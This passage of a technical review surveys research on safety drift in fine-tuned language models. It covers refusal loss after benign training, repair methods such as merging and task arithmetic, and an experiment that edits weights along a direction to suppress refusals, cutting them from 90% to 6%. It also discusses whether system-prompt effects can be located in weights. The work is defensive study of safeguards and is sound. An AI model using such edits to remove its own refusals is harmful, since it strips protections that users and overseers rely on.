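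Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They used LoRA to train Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on reasoning, medical conversations, code and tool use, with three random seeds each. Merging often brought the attack success rate close to its original level while keeping or improving performance on the new task. Llama 3 8B also recovered most of the ability to follow formatting instructions that it had lost in training.

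Weight decay, which pulls the trained weights toward zero, improved safety only slightly. In LoRA those weights are A and B, so weight decay shrinks the correction and resembles an L2 penalty toward the original model. Merging lets a developer try many values of λ without retraining. The pharmacy could test each value on dose questions with its safety prompt. Farn and colleagues did not run this kind of test with any system prompt.

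Other forms of merging reduce task performance more. For each weight, MagMax keeps the larger of the changes from safety training and task training. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, it reduced attack success after code training from 46.4% to 9.3%, but the share of coding problems solved fell from 20.7% to 14.6%.

### SafeTune and the problem of comparing repairs

Researchers have rarely tested these methods under the same conditions. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) found that more than 60% of 24 recent defenses used a combination of datasets that no other method did. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, address this with SafeTune, a software library that measures lost refusals, runs many repair methods and evaluates them with the same tests.

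One study used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data. The average refusal rate across seven tests fell in 15 of 16 cases. Training on math lowered it by at most 5.6 points, while training on the Dolly instruction dataset lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B but by 64.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, so the damage is hard to predict from the type of data alone.

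The table gives average refusal rates for three repairs. Task arithmetic, which takes seconds, adds a multiple of the weight change produced by separate safety training. SafeGrad repeats the later training with a safety constraint, and NPO trains the finished model against harmful answers.

| Model and later training | Original | Unrepaired | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
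| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Changing the weights directly worked best when the damage was mild, and further training worked better when it was severe. Each figure comes from a single run. Many of the refusal rates after repair are higher than the original rate, so these repairs changed the old behavior instead of restoring it. Seth and colleagues warn that a higher score does not by itself show that a model is safer, because a model that refuses everything would also score well.

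A case study in finance shows that a repair can fail to restore a specific rule. After training on 1,035 loan decisions, a model's general refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But its refusal rate for requests that violated fair-lending rules fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Repairing the weights raised the general refusal rate to 93.5%, above its original level, but lowered the share of biased justifications only to 91.7%. The pharmacy could have the same problem if it repaired its model with general safety data and never tested the rule about doses.

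### A weight edit that lasted longer than its effect

Many of these methods assume that a behavior will survive if the weights or directions responsible for it stay in place. Glass, Tucker and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) by writing two behaviors into models' weights and then training the models further. Activation steering changes a model's activations along a direction associated with a behavior. To find the direction, the researchers averaged the activations on prompts that produce the behavior and subtracted the average on prompts that don't.

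With d now standing for this direction, scaled to length 1, and a for the strength of the edit, the new weights are

W′ = W − a × ddᵀW

The formula reduces whatever the matrix W writes along d, or amplifies it if the sign is changed to a plus. The researchers edited matrices throughout each model. One edit suppressed refusals, and the other shortened answers. They found the direction for shorter answers by comparing the model's activations on questions with and without the instruction "Give a very brief summary response, without preamble," so the direction captures the effect of a prompt. They kept the instruction in place when they tested answer length, so the edit strengthened the prompt's effect but did not replace the prompt.

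They edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then updated all the weights in two separate experiments. One used SFT on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, about 0.1% of which were refusals. The other used about 420 steps of RL with a reward model that gave low scores to harmful answers. The table shows averages across the five models.

| Behavior | Before edit | After edit | After SFT | After RL |
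|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answers in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

SFT removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average, ranging from 44% in Llama-3-8B to 100% in SOLAR-10.7B. The brevity edit's effect survived SFT in the three Llama models, but SFT removed 71% of it in Qwen3-14B and all of it in SOLAR. Both edits kept nearly all their effect after RL. However, the RL and SFT experiments used different data and settings, including a learning rate ten times lower for RL, so they don't show that RL preserves the edits better than SFT does.

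A control run suggests that the edit, not the RL, kept answers short. After the same RL, unedited models averaged 95.9 tokens per answer and edited models 59.4. The researchers attribute the different results after SFT to the training data, which contained some refusals but little that directly opposed short answers. They did not test this by varying the number of refusals.

They then checked whether the returning refusals came from training that had reversed the edit. If E is the edit and U is the change during later training, the reversed share is

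−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two and adds up the results. The share averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%, a maximum that occurred in SOLAR, where refusals had fully returned. Across all 20 runs, the recovery of the old behavior had no significant correlation with the recovery of the old weights along d.

Training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along d as along random directions. But these changes were nearly at right angles to those that would have restored the original weights. The models must have recovered their refusals in some other way, which the researchers did not identify. They measured only the types of matrix that had been edited, so the relevant changes may have been in other types.

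A developer who checked only the edit would have found more than 99% of it intact and might have concluded that its effect had survived. A penalty that protects only selected weights or directions could fail in the same way. The experiment did not test whether models that stay closer to their starting weights overall also keep more of their behavior. But a change confined to one direction can have a large effect, since the edit reduced refusals from 90% to 6%.

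A Fisher penalty over all the weights could in principle cover these other routes, but only while the changes stay small enough for the approximation to hold. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes limiting changes in both weights and activations, because activations can still drift when only the weights are limited.

### Can a prompt effect be located in the weights?

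A developer can't isolate and freeze the weights behind a prompt's effect, as they could with a steering edit or a LoRA adapter, because the effect arises when the model's ordinary weights process the prompt together with the user's message. The weights that help the pharmacy's model apply the rule about doses also help it read refund requests. Later training could weaken the rule's effect by changing how the model represents the prompt, how strongly later tokens attend to it, or how the model uses that information to answer.

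The best reply is that only a small part of the model may be responsible for much of this behavior. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) is more relevant to prompts because it studies how hints in the input change a model's answers. Training the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints was enough to make it follow hints in chat format. Replacing the activations of eight attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers, while replacing those of random heads undid at most 3%.

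This is strong evidence that a few components can carry much of the influence of text in the input. But finding them may not be enough. In the same experiment, the heads were already present in the base model, and a small amount of unrelated training greatly changed how much they affected its answers. Freezing the heads would not necessarily prevent this, because training other weights can change the information the heads receive. The prompt-position tests by Zhao and colleagues don't settle this, because they located learned behavior in the input and not in a set of weights.

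The pharmacy could look for the weights that matter most by computing their importance on the same dose questions with and without its prompt. It would then need to check its selection by disturbing those weights. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for safety in general, disturbing between 0.1% and 5% of the weights and comparing the effect with that of disturbing an equal number of random weights. If the selected weights support the prompt's effect, disturbing them should change answers given with the prompt much more than answers given without it. If both change equally, the weights probably support dose answers in general.

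Another solution is to add weights dedicated to the system prompt. *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) adds new attention layers to a frozen model that let every token draw information directly from the system prompt. The layers are meant to make the prompt harder for users to override and to stop its influence from fading in long conversations. A developer could freeze these layers during later training, but their effect could still change if that training altered the other weights, because their inputs come from the rest of the model.
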